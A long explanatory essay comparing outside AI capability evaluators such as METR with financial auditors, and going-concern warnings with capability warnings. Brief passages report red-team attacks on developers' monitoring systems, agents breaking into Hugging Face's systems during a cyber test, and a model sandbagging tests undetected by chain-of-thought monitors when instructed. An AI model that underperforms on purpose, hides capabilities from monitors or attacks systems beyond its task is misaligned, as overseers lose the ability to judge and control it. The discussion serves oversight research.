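Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed outside evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR lacked the independence, the staff and the authority for such a role.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. Auditors appear to be lenient towards former colleagues, which gives some reason for concern about such ties, although friendship does not make someone's findings wrong.

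Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving once funded the organisation METR split off from, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was meant for METR from the start but admits to having no proof. Gyges's other complaint is that METR gets free tokens. Gyges accepts that METR would never resell them but points out that they are worth millions of dollars.

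METR's published policies address part of this. METR says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But the donation rule covers employees, and Gyges's complaint is about investors. METR's long list of other funders is a better answer, because an organisation with many donors can risk annoying one of them.

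Gyges says METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR lists 27 technical staff, who also have research to do and other developers to assess. METR's study of the speed-up took eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks of work. That was enough to discover that "less than two" meant "just below two", but it would not be enough to monitor what a company of Anthropic's size does every day.

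The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Gyges writes that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice", whereas a bank cannot opt out of supervision. There is some evidence against the prediction that METR would hold back as a result, since it openly criticised Anthropic in its November reports, less than two months after Gyges's essay appeared. But the reports don't give METR any power to stop a release or to keep its desks, and an evaluator with independent judgement can still have no way to make anyone act on it.

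### What two disagreements can and cannot show

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still contradict it in public, as METR did in May and again in November. METR also published the results of three-week attacks on the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that each exercise found new weaknesses.

Anthropic also did not visibly punish METR for the May review. By mid-August METR's staff were working on the speed-up study, and in October they received employee-like access. OpenAI signed its own agreement with METR less than four weeks after METR published the weaknesses in its monitoring. METR seems to have lost little by speaking out, at least with criticism of this kind, and a reputation for candour may even have made it more attractive to developers that wanted credible reviews.

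But neither disagreement hurt Anthropic much. In both, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk was low. The finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast alarms people who worry about AI, but it might encourage an investor. It also supports Amodei's public argument that developers should slow down together, and White writes in the letter that Anthropic broadly agrees with it. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release, just before a profitable launch, would test the relationship much more.

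The published record can't show how METR would behave then, or how often it has already kept quiet. Suppose an evaluator disagrees with developers ten times, publishes the two mildest disagreements and drops the other eight to protect its access. The public would see two honest, well-argued criticisms, just as it does now. Nothing suggests that METR has done this, but audit files also don't show when threats against auditors have succeeded.

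METR is a poor guide to other evaluators. Its income doesn't depend on the companies it examines, it is well known, and it has negotiated the right to say what they removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, although it may now expect another offer.

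Both disagreements also involved Anthropic, which invited METR in and published enough for METR to criticise. A developer that shares less gives evaluators less to contradict, so it may have a cleaner record than a more open competitor.

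## Whether a going-concern warning brings on the bankruptcy

A going-concern warning can scare off the lenders and suppliers that a weak company depends on, and so help cause the failure it warns about. Audit researchers call this the self-fulfilling effect, or inducement. If the effect is large, auditors have a legitimate reason to hesitate before issuing a warning, and some warnings came true only because auditors issued them.

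### How a warning can lead to default

A going-concern warning can bring on bankruptcy most directly through loan contracts. Lenders usually attach conditions to a loan, called covenants, and a borrower that breaks one is in default even if it has made every payment. Menon and Williams (2016), in *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*, studied a covenant that forbids the borrower to receive a going-concern warning. They expected to find it more often in longer loans and in loans to weaker borrowers, and their results generally supported this.

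Suppose a company has $10 million in cash and owes $8 million this year. It also has a $50 million bank loan that isn't due for another four years but contains this covenant. The company can pay what it owes unless the auditor issues a warning, which would let the bank demand the $50 million immediately. The company couldn't pay that, so whichever opinion the auditor gave would turn out to be correct. In practice, the bank may waive the breach in return for a fee or a higher interest rate, since it could also lose money if the company went bankrupt.

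Menon and Williams predicted that auditors would be more likely, not less, to warn companies with such a covenant. Their results generally supported this prediction as well, and these companies also paid higher audit fees. Perhaps auditors are more careful when they know that a lender is relying on their report.

A warning also makes new loans more expensive. *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2016) compares loans that American companies took out in the year after a clean audit opinion with loans taken out after other opinions. Interest rates were 1.07 percentage points higher on average after a going-concern opinion. According to a summary by the business school of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2018), after any opinion that was not clean, lenders also used 3.8% fewer covenants based on accounting figures and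 4.2% more general covenants, which usually name events that oblige the borrower to repay part of the loan.

On a $50 million loan, the higher rate would cost $535,000 a year, which would hurt a company but rarely bankrupt it. However, the average leaves out companies that every bank turned away, and a warning would be most likely to bankrupt those. Companies with warnings are also riskier borrowers, so they would have paid more anyway, though Chen and colleagues found that lenders did learn something new about credit risk from the warnings.

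Suppliers can do similar damage without any contract clause. A company that buys $1 million of goods a month and normally pays after 60 days will need about $2 million in extra cash if its suppliers start asking for payment on delivery.

### What investors react to

A warning could also hurt a company by driving down its share price, which makes it harder to raise money by selling new shares. Peixinho and Taffler (2010), in *Are analysts misleading investors?*, found that over the three days around a warning, share prices fell relative to the wider market by at least 6.9% if analysts followed the company and by 2.9% if none did. Analysts may have left investors too optimistic, so the warning came as more of a shock.

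But Myers, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications*, found that companies released most new going-concern warnings together with the year's earnings. For a company in trouble, the earnings announcement often includes other bad news, such as a breach of a loan contract or a large write-down.

Myers and colleagues separated the effect of the warning from that of the earnings news by looking at companies that had published their earnings first and the warning later. If the warning itself mattered to investors, these companies' shares should have fallen again when it came out. The second fall was statistically weak and much smaller than earlier research had suggested. Companies that published both together later went bankrupt at about the same rate as these companies, so neither group was much stronger than the other.

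Investors who have just read terrible earnings may expect a warning, so the price may fall early and move little on the day the warning comes. Even so, Myers and colleagues found that managers' own disclosures in the earnings announcement, not the warning, seemed to give investors the information they used to anticipate bankruptcy. *Anticipation and Reaction to Going Concern Modified Audit Opinions by Sophisticated Investors*, however, reports that pension funds and other institutional investors sold more heavily when the auditor gave more serious reasons for the warning, which suggests that they did learn something from its wording.

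A going-concern warning may still help bring on a bankruptcy even if share prices barely react to it. If a loan contract forbids such a warning, the bank can demand repayment when one is issued, even if it learned nothing new from it.

### Why warned companies fail more often

Warned companies go bankrupt far more often than others, but they would do so even if warnings were harmless, because auditors base their warnings partly on documents that outsiders can't see. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 companies whose published accounts look the same. It assumes that the auditors know of serious bad news at 100 of them and that the warnings have no effect on anyone.

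| | Warned | Bankruptcies | Not warned | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor knows bad news | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Auditor knows of none | 100 | 1 (1%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| All companies | 180 | 17 (9.4%) | 820 | 12 (1.5%) |

A researcher who had only the published accounts would see the bottom row, where warned companies failed more than six times as often as apparently identical companies without a warning. The researcher could easily conclude that the warnings had caused the difference.

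Real comparisons can be even more lopsided. When Myers and colleagues matched warned companies to unwarned ones with similar profits, debts and measures of distress, about 9.0% of the warned companies went bankrupt, compared with 0.5% of the others. They took this as a sign that much of the distress was not reflected in the published figures, and stopped using matching. Someone who believes that warnings bring on bankruptcy could take the same gap as proof.

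Warnings can't have caused more bankruptcies than there were, which limits how large their effect can be. In the data of Carson and colleagues, 1.7% of warned companies went bankrupt within a year, so the warnings added at most 1.7 percentage points to the average warned company's risk. The limit is higher for companies warned for the first time. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports* covers 2,921 first-time warnings in the US between 1999 and 2015, and 16.8% of those companies entered bankruptcy within a year.

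### Matched companies in four countries

The British and Australian studies found no self-fulfilling effect. Citron and Taffler (2001), in *Ethical Behaviour in the U.K. Audit Profession*, examined distressed British companies with audit reports published between 1986 and 1993. Companies with a warning were no more likely to fail than those without. Three out of four warnings were not followed by failure before the next set of accounts. The severity of a company's financial distress seemed to explain both the warnings and the failures. In their matched Australian sample, Carey and colleagues found no evidence that a first warning made failure more likely.

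These results are surprising because, if auditors know things that the accounts don't reveal, warned companies should fail more often than matched companies even when the warning does no harm. A study that finds no difference therefore finds no evidence of either a self-fulfilling effect or private knowledge. Both could be close to zero. But failures are uncommon, so a sample from one country over a few years may simply contain too few of them to reveal a moderate difference. Some warnings may also have helped companies survive, offsetting the harm that others did.

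Vanstraelen (2003), in *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect*, reported that going-concern opinions significantly increased the probability of bankruptcy among Belgian companies. These companies must engage an auditor for three years at a time, and the study also found that clients warned in the third year were four times as likely to change auditors at the end of the term as clients warned earlier. Another 2003 study, by Gaeremynck and Willekens, allowed for the auditor's report and the company's closure to influence each other, and its results for private Belgian companies also pointed towards a self-fulfilling effect.

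Belgian companies depend heavily on borrowing, so a warning that alarms banks could do more damage there than in Britain. But a bank that has lent to a company for years knows it well and might learn less from the auditor. The difference between the countries could also come from how the researchers chose and compared their companies.

In *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* (2022), Gleason, Nagle and colleagues compared American companies with a similar risk of distress and found that those that received a going-concern warning were more likely to go bankrupt the next year. They took this as confirmation that the warnings help bring on bankruptcy, but that interpretation assumes that auditors had no important private knowledge. The link was stronger around 2002, after Enron and during the passage of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but no stronger than usual in the financial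 crisis of 2007–2008.

That pattern is some evidence against the self-fulfilling explanation. If warnings bankrupt companies by cutting off credit, the link between warnings and bankruptcy should be strongest when credit is scarce. Perhaps, though, banks were refusing so many borrowers in 2008 that a warning made little difference. The stronger link in 2002 could also have arisen without warnings causing bankruptcies, since auditors who investigated more thoroughly after Enron would have known more about their clients and predicted bankruptcy better.

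Studies of whether warnings improve bankruptcy forecasts have the same difficulty. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* uses American data from 1992 to 2018 and reports that a warning was associated with a 20% to 56% higher probability of bankruptcy, controlling for analysts' forecasts and for accounting and market figures. Gutiérrez Caro found that warnings improved default predictions even in models that already included credit ratings. Both results may mean that auditors have information the other predictors lack, but warnings that caused defaults would also predict them well.

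### Assuming different amounts of private knowledge

Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions*, tried to separate warnings that predict a bankruptcy from warnings that cause one. Some of the same researchers used a different method in *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* (Papakostas and colleagues, 2021). Because nobody outside the audit can measure what auditors privately know, they assumed different amounts of private knowledge and calculated how much of the link between warnings and bankruptcy would remain in each case.

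They used 20,773 yearly observations of American companies. The model behind the calculation has three parts:

probability of a warning = Φ(g + u)

probability of bankruptcy without a warning = Φ(b₀ + u)

probability of bankruptcy after a warning = Φ(b₁ + u)

Φ is the probit formula Lennox used to turn a score into a probability. The scores g, b₀ and b₁ depend on what the public knows about the company, such as its debts and profits. The term u stands for bad news that only the auditor has. It appears in all three lines because such news makes the auditor more likely to warn and the company more likely to go bankrupt, whether or not the auditor warns. The self-fulfilling effect is the gap between b₁ and b₀.

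The value of u varies from company to company and averages zero. Its spread (standard deviation) measures how much auditors know that others don't. A company with a score of −2 has a 2.3% chance of bankruptcy. A typical piece of bad news raises that chance to 6.7% if the spread is 0.5, and to 15.9% if it is 1.0.

The researchers first use public records to estimate three frequencies for each kind of company: how often auditors warn, how often warned companies go bankrupt, and how often unwarned ones do. The estimates come from a machine-learning method built from many small decision trees. The researchers then pick a spread for u and solve for the values of g, b₀ and b₁ that would produce those frequencies. With these values, they compare the same company's chance of bankruptcy with and without a warning, averaging over the private news it might have. They then repeat the calculation with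 other assumptions about u.

Different spreads can reproduce the same three frequencies, so we can't tell from the data which one is right. An older method, the bivariate probit, does estimate the amount of private knowledge from the data, but only by assuming that each public figure has a straight-line effect on the scores. If the true relationship is curved, the curve may show up in the estimate as private knowledge.

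The results depend greatly on the assumption. The first two columns of figures below come from Papakostas and colleagues. The last column describes an imaginary company whose risk would match both.

| Assumed private knowledge | Risk with a warning divided by risk without | Percentage points added | A company that fits both figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 0.5 | 33.9 | 4.1 | 0.12% rises to 4.2% |
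| Spread of 1.0 | 4.08 | 0.7 | 0.23% rises to 0.93% |
| One skewed distribution | 1.51 | 0.3 | 0.59% rises to 0.89% |

Doubling the spread cuts the ratio from 33.9 to about 4. Using one skewed distribution, in which good and bad news are not symmetric, removes most of the remaining effect.

The ratios look large partly because most companies are very unlikely to go bankrupt. A warning that raises a safe company's risk from 0.01% to 0.5% multiplies it by 50 but adds only half a percentage point. A warning that raises a weak company's risk from 20% to 30% does far more harm, adding 10 percentage points, but the ratio is only 1.5. Papakostas and colleagues use Apple in 2001 to illustrate the problem. No auditor was about to warn Apple, so any estimate of how a warning would have affected it has to be based on very different companies.

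The percentage-point figures are more useful to an auditor, but they are averages over companies that were mostly in no danger of a warning. The effect on a company close to getting a warning could be several times larger.

The 33.9 is hard to believe. A warning that multiplied the risk of bankruptcy that much should be an excellent predictor, but adding warnings to Gutiérrez Caro's model raised the number of defaults it predicted by only 4.4%. The 4.1 points also exceed the 1.7-point limit in Carson and colleagues' data. A figure of 4.1 points is possible in Papakostas and colleagues' sample, where warned companies went bankrupt much more often, but it can't be true of warned American companies in general. A spread of 0.5 probably understates what auditors learn during an audit.

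Another way to judge the problem is the E-value, which Papakostas and colleagues compare with their own method. It measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a link completely. For a risk ratio R, the formula is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

In the matched comparison by Myers and colleagues, 9.0% of the companies with a warning went bankrupt, against 0.5% of those without one, which gives a ratio of 18 and an E-value of about 35. To account for the whole gap, something known only to the auditor would have to make both a warning and a bankruptcy about 35 times as likely. A bank's private refusal to renew a loan could have that large an effect on bankruptcy, for example by raising a company's risk from 0.5% to 20%, which is 40 times as high. An E-value can't show how much of the gap such knowledge explains, so trying out different spreads has an advantage over it.

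Papakostas and colleagues also assume that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely. This may be wrong, because a warning can push managers or a parent company to rescue the business, and Hardies and colleagues mention that a warning might help a company survive. The assumption can also make a small effect appear where none exists. If warnings had no effect, random error would make some companies' estimates slightly positive and others slightly negative, and ruling out the negative ones would leave an average above zero. The 0.3 points in the bottom row is therefore weak evidence that warnings cause any bankruptcies.

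The estimated effect of a warning depended partly on the company's credit rating and its debt relative to its size, as one would expect if warnings harm companies through their lenders.

Even a modest ratio would change how accurate auditors look. If the true ratio among warned companies were 1.51, about a third of their bankruptcies would not have happened without the warning. That would be about 80 of the 238 bankruptcies that auditors had warned about in Carson and colleagues' data. Without those 80, auditors identified 158 of the 316 companies that would have failed anyway, which lowers their detection rate from 60% to 50%.

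A bankruptcy caused by a warning isn't always a loss to the public. Studies that count bankruptcies within a year can't distinguish a company that would have recovered from one that would have collapsed six months later. In the second case, the warning may save new lenders and suppliers from losing money on the company, even though the bankruptcy is attributed to it in the statistics.

### How the fear of causing a bankruptcy changes the decision

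The threshold formula assumed that the client's chance of failing was the same whether or not the auditor warned. Let p now be the chance of failure without a warning, and d the amount that a warning adds. Let L be what the auditor loses if its warning brings down a company that would have survived. If a warning about a company that was going to fail anyway costs the auditor nothing, the threshold becomes

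p* = (C_false + d × (L − C_false)) / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose that a false alarm and a miss each cost $1 million, as in the lawsuit example, and that a warning adds 10 percentage points to the risk of bankruptcy. If the auditor loses nothing when its warning ruins the client, its threshold for warning falls from 50% to 45%. It is more willing to warn because some warnings that would have been false alarms cause bankruptcies that it seems to have predicted.

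Real auditors do lose fees when a warning destroys a client. The $1 million cost of a false alarm came from a 20% chance of losing a client worth $5 million in fees. If the warning destroys the client, the auditor loses the whole $5 million, and the threshold for warning rises to 70%. Guilt would raise it further, as would a lawsuit from the client's owners if they could persuade a court that a warning without good grounds had ruined a sound company. If a warning added only 0.7 percentage points to the risk of bankruptcy, the threshold would rise from 50% to just 51%. Auditors who hesitate for this reason therefore need to believe that the effect on their own client is much larger than that average.

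Tucker, Matsumura and Subramanyam (2003), in *Going-concern judgments*, tested this kind of behaviour in an experiment based on a mathematical model, with participants playing either the auditor or the client. The auditor gave the client a forecast of its survival and revealed which opinion it intended to give, and the client could then try to avoid a warning by switching auditors. When the game included a self-fulfilling effect, auditors gave fewer going-concern opinions and clients switched more often, as the model predicted. Some participants departed from the model and stuck to a single strategy, consistent with avoiding losses, taking risks or playing against the other side.

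In the game, the researchers decide whether warnings cause failures, and the players know what they decided. Real auditors have only a belief about this, which may be wrong. In an experiment published in 2011, Guiral and colleagues found that concern about the self-fulfilling effect influenced how auditors treated the evidence. This is a more serious problem than a higher threshold for issuing a warning, because an auditor who stays silent due to a high threshold can still estimate the risk correctly, while one who reads the evidence too favorably underestimates it.

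Citron and Taffler found no evidence that a going-concern warning brings on bankruptcy, but they suggest a reason the belief survived in Britain. An auditor in a bitter argument with managers can end it by agreeing that a warning would only make things worse. The auditor then keeps the client and can feel that it has protected the company's staff and shareholders. The profession's ethical guidelines don't allow this, since they require a true and fair opinion whatever the consequences. Citron and Taffler argue that the guidelines won't influence such decisions much unless they are better enforced.

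The form of the warning may add to the fear. *The Sharman Report*, from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, blamed a system in which companies either disclose significant doubts or disclose nothing. A nervous bank may then treat a manageable problem as an imminent collapse.

If auditors do withhold warnings where they expect them to cause the most harm, the existing studies will tend to understate how much a warning contributes to bankruptcy. A company with a fragile loan agreement and a good chance of recovery would get a clean opinion, so researchers could not observe what a warning would have done to it. They would see only the effect of warnings on companies that were certain to fail anyway.

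## What a capability warning sets off and how its accuracy could be judged

A going-concern warning may help bring on the bankruptcy it warns about, whereas a capability warning should help prevent harm, because developers respond to it with safeguards. The statistical model in *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* leaves out any such preventive effect, but prevention is the purpose of a capability warning. Prevention also makes these warnings hard to score, because the better the safeguards work, the less harm there will be to show that a warning was right.

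### What developers do after a warning

Developers decide for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold, so an outside evaluator's warning leads to stronger safeguards only if the developer accepts it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Part of the standard addresses misuse through classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rest protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. One of Anthropic's more than 100 security controls limits how fast data can leave its secure computers. The weights take up so much space that this limit gives staff time to notice a theft and stop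 it.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. At the AI-research threshold, Anthropic commits only to pursuing the relevant goals in a roadmap it writes itself. A correct warning about biology therefore commits Anthropic to more than a correct warning about automated research does.

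When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it also paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, says the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Some of the new safeguards would probably have come without the warning, because agents running a cyberattack test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had then paused some of its training for two weeks.

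Both companies still released their models. OpenAI released Astra to the public but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Claude Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access. A developer that can still sell most of its model's capabilities has less reason to resent a warning than a company whose bank may call in its loan.

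Safeguards still have drawbacks, and honest users bear most of the harm from false alarms. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and seemingly unrelated tasks. In August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. If Anthropic judged correctly, most of the earlier blocks had stopped people who posed little danger. But Anthropic could correct that mistake by adjusting a filter, whereas an auditor can't reverse a bankruptcy caused by a mistaken warning.

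A company can adopt a safeguard and still leave some users uncovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025, when it first released a model with them, until April 2026. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 would have overestimated the protection.

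### Whether a warning can add to the danger

An auditor's going-concern doubt can put a company in default through a clause in its loans. A capability warning has no close equivalent, because announcing that a model has a dangerous capability can't give it that capability, but the warning could still make harm more likely. An attacker might learn from the publicity which model to try or which company's weights to steal. A rival developer might take the announcement as proof that the capability is achievable and hurry to match it.

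There is little evidence for either effect. Fortune (2025) covered OpenAI's warning that its ChatGPT agent might help someone make a biological weapon, which shows that such announcements reach a large audience. It doesn't show that anyone tried to misuse the agent because of the coverage, or that a competitor changed its plans. Developers do seem to take the risk of prompting misuse seriously. OpenAI left details of attacks that outside testers had used to hijack the agent out of its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) to avoid helping future attackers.

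If a warning names the capability but not the method, a would-be attacker learns less from it, which limits the risk that the warning helps cause the harm it describes. But the warning is also harder for other experts to check, so errors can be more difficult to find.

### Two ways to score the same warnings

A capability warning can be scored by whether the model had the capability or by whether harm followed. The two scores can differ greatly, as an example with invented numbers shows.

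Suppose an evaluator examines 100 models, 10 of which have a dangerous capability. The evaluator is about as accurate as the auditors in Carson and colleagues' data, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. It flags 6 of the 10 dangerous models and about 14 of the 90 harmless ones:

| | Has the capability | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 76 | 80 |
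| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

These warnings are useful when judged against models' actual capabilities. A flagged model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for an unflagged one.

Now suppose that each dangerous model would cause one disaster without extra safeguards, and that developers apply safeguards only to flagged models. If the safeguards work perfectly, the 6 dangerous models that the evaluator caught cause no disasters, and the 4 that it missed cause one each. Someone who counts disasters will conclude that the evaluator predicted none of them and raised 20 false alarms, even though its warnings prevented 6 of 10 disasters.

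The safeguards don't have to be perfect to distort the score:

| Share of harm that safeguards stop | Disasters among the 20 flagged models | Disasters among the 80 others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (30%) | 4 (5%) |
| Half | 3 (15%) | 4 (5%) |
| Five-sixths | 1 (5%) | 4 (5%) |
| All | 0 | 4 (5%) |

Once safeguards stop more than five-sixths of the harm, flagged models have a better safety record than unflagged models. A developer could then cite that record as proof that the warnings were exaggerated. The evaluator's tests are equally good in every row, so the differences come only from the safeguards.

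The self-fulfilling effect makes auditors look more accurate than they are, whereas effective safeguards make an AI evaluator look less accurate.

Real disasters are also likely to be much rarer than in the illustration. If a dangerous model without extra safeguards had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the 4 missed models would probably cause none that year, and the evaluator would seem to have missed nothing. A year without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that nobody missed a dangerous capability.

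Harm can also make a correct decision not to warn look like a missed warning. OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical when the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If the model involved was below the threshold, OpenAI did not miss a warning, because a model can do damage without being able to attack many well-defended systems on its own.

### Three declarations made without proof

Developers have several times declared that a model might have a capability before they could show that it did. These declarations are the closest thing to a record of capability warnings.

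In May 2025, Anthropic made the first of the three decisions considered here when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined that the model needed them. In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so it "could not rule out the need" for the protections. It added that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

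OpenAI followed in July 2025 by treating ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High biological capability. It defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and admitted that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any single one looking important.

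The test results pointed in different directions:

| Test of ChatGPT agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the average human score of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| Correcting errors in laboratory instructions | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | Above the 63% that marked the top fifth of PhD experts, but no higher than the 80% expert consensus |
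| Ten hard questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3 |

OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and that some of its errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The threshold was about novices, but this evidence better supports a warning about trained biologists.

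The third declaration, OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra, is the only one of the three that the company later confirmed. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack took control outside its protective sandbox. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the computer.

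A working attack is strong evidence of a capability. Deciding whether that capability meets OpenAI's threshold still takes some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have more evidence and good reason not to publish it.

No comparable demonstration showed whether the two biological warnings were accurate. OpenAI could safely let Astra attack a test computer, but no responsible company would ask a novice to make a real biological weapon. Biological tests have to rely on questions, harmless substitutes and experts' opinions. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same High classification as ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence, so the second decision can't confirm the first.

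### What the 2026 classifications add

By 2026 Anthropic was using the label CB-1 for models that crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 is for models that could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's view on CB-1 became firmer during the year. In June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5 for such weapons. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. By September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2.

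These judgements suggest that the May 2025 warning was at worst early. They don't show that Opus 4 itself had the capability, because Mythos 5.1 is a much later model. An audit client is still the same company a year after a warning, but a developer may have replaced its model several times by then. If a warning about one model counted as correct whenever a later model had the capability, almost any warning would eventually count as correct.

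The CB-2 decisions are harder to judge. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold, but asked what result would have changed the company's mind. He cites an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

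Each of these numbers could support a different decision. If Anthropic had stated beforehand that a feasibility score of, say, 6 would trigger CB-2, outsiders could see how close the model came and whether the company followed its rule. Without a cut-off, they can't tell whether a developer's failure to warn is due to a weak test result or a reluctance to warn.

Changes in a threshold's wording also make warnings harder to score. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. A model that helped in another way could have justified a warning in April but not in June. A fair score has to use the wording in force when the evaluator gave its opinion.

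### Why tests miss capabilities

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been prompted badly.

In a test called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better tools and instructions, known as scaffolding. It exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An evaluator who relied on the first result would have missed a capability the model already had.

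Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, can fail for ordinary reasons. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, the product seemed to change. It began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of searching and reasoning at length, and it did worse than the older o3 on some of the biology questions. SecureBio noticed the change because it had earlier results for comparison. An evaluator with access for only a day or two might have reported the low score as the model's limit.

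For misuse, an evaluator only needs to find what attackers could get a model to do, but that still requires being better at elicitation than the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think this is realistic against amateurs but may not be against governments. Evaluators have an advantage if the developer lets them test a version that doesn't refuse requests, but they lose it if someone steals the weights.

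A model's capabilities can also improve after the test, since new scaffolding or further training may let it do something in December that nobody could get it to do in June. If the evaluator gave no warning in June, whether that counts as a miss depends on what it was supposed to judge. It may have been right if it was asked about the model with the tools available that month. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, which would at least make clear what the evaluator had judged.

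Developers hope to see weaker versions of a dangerous skill before the skill itself appears, which would give them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the weaker and full versions could appear together, for instance when one improvement in training makes a model better at many tasks. Frequent testing reduces this risk but can't remove it.

A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without being detected by monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. This shows that Astra can hide a capability, but not that it chose to, and OpenAI found it more likely overall than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. Sandbagging also wouldn't undermine the finding that Astra is Critical, since a model that held back would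 be even more capable than it looked.

The problem is more serious for a negative finding. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibility that the company's models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. The nearest equivalent in auditing is a manager who deceives the auditor. But an auditor can ask the bank to confirm a balance, while an AI evaluator has few sources of evidence about a model that don't depend on the model's own behaviour.

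Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that can browse the web may find the answers to a test instead of working them out, a problem known as contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the material. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have copied from the internet.

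### What an error rate would require

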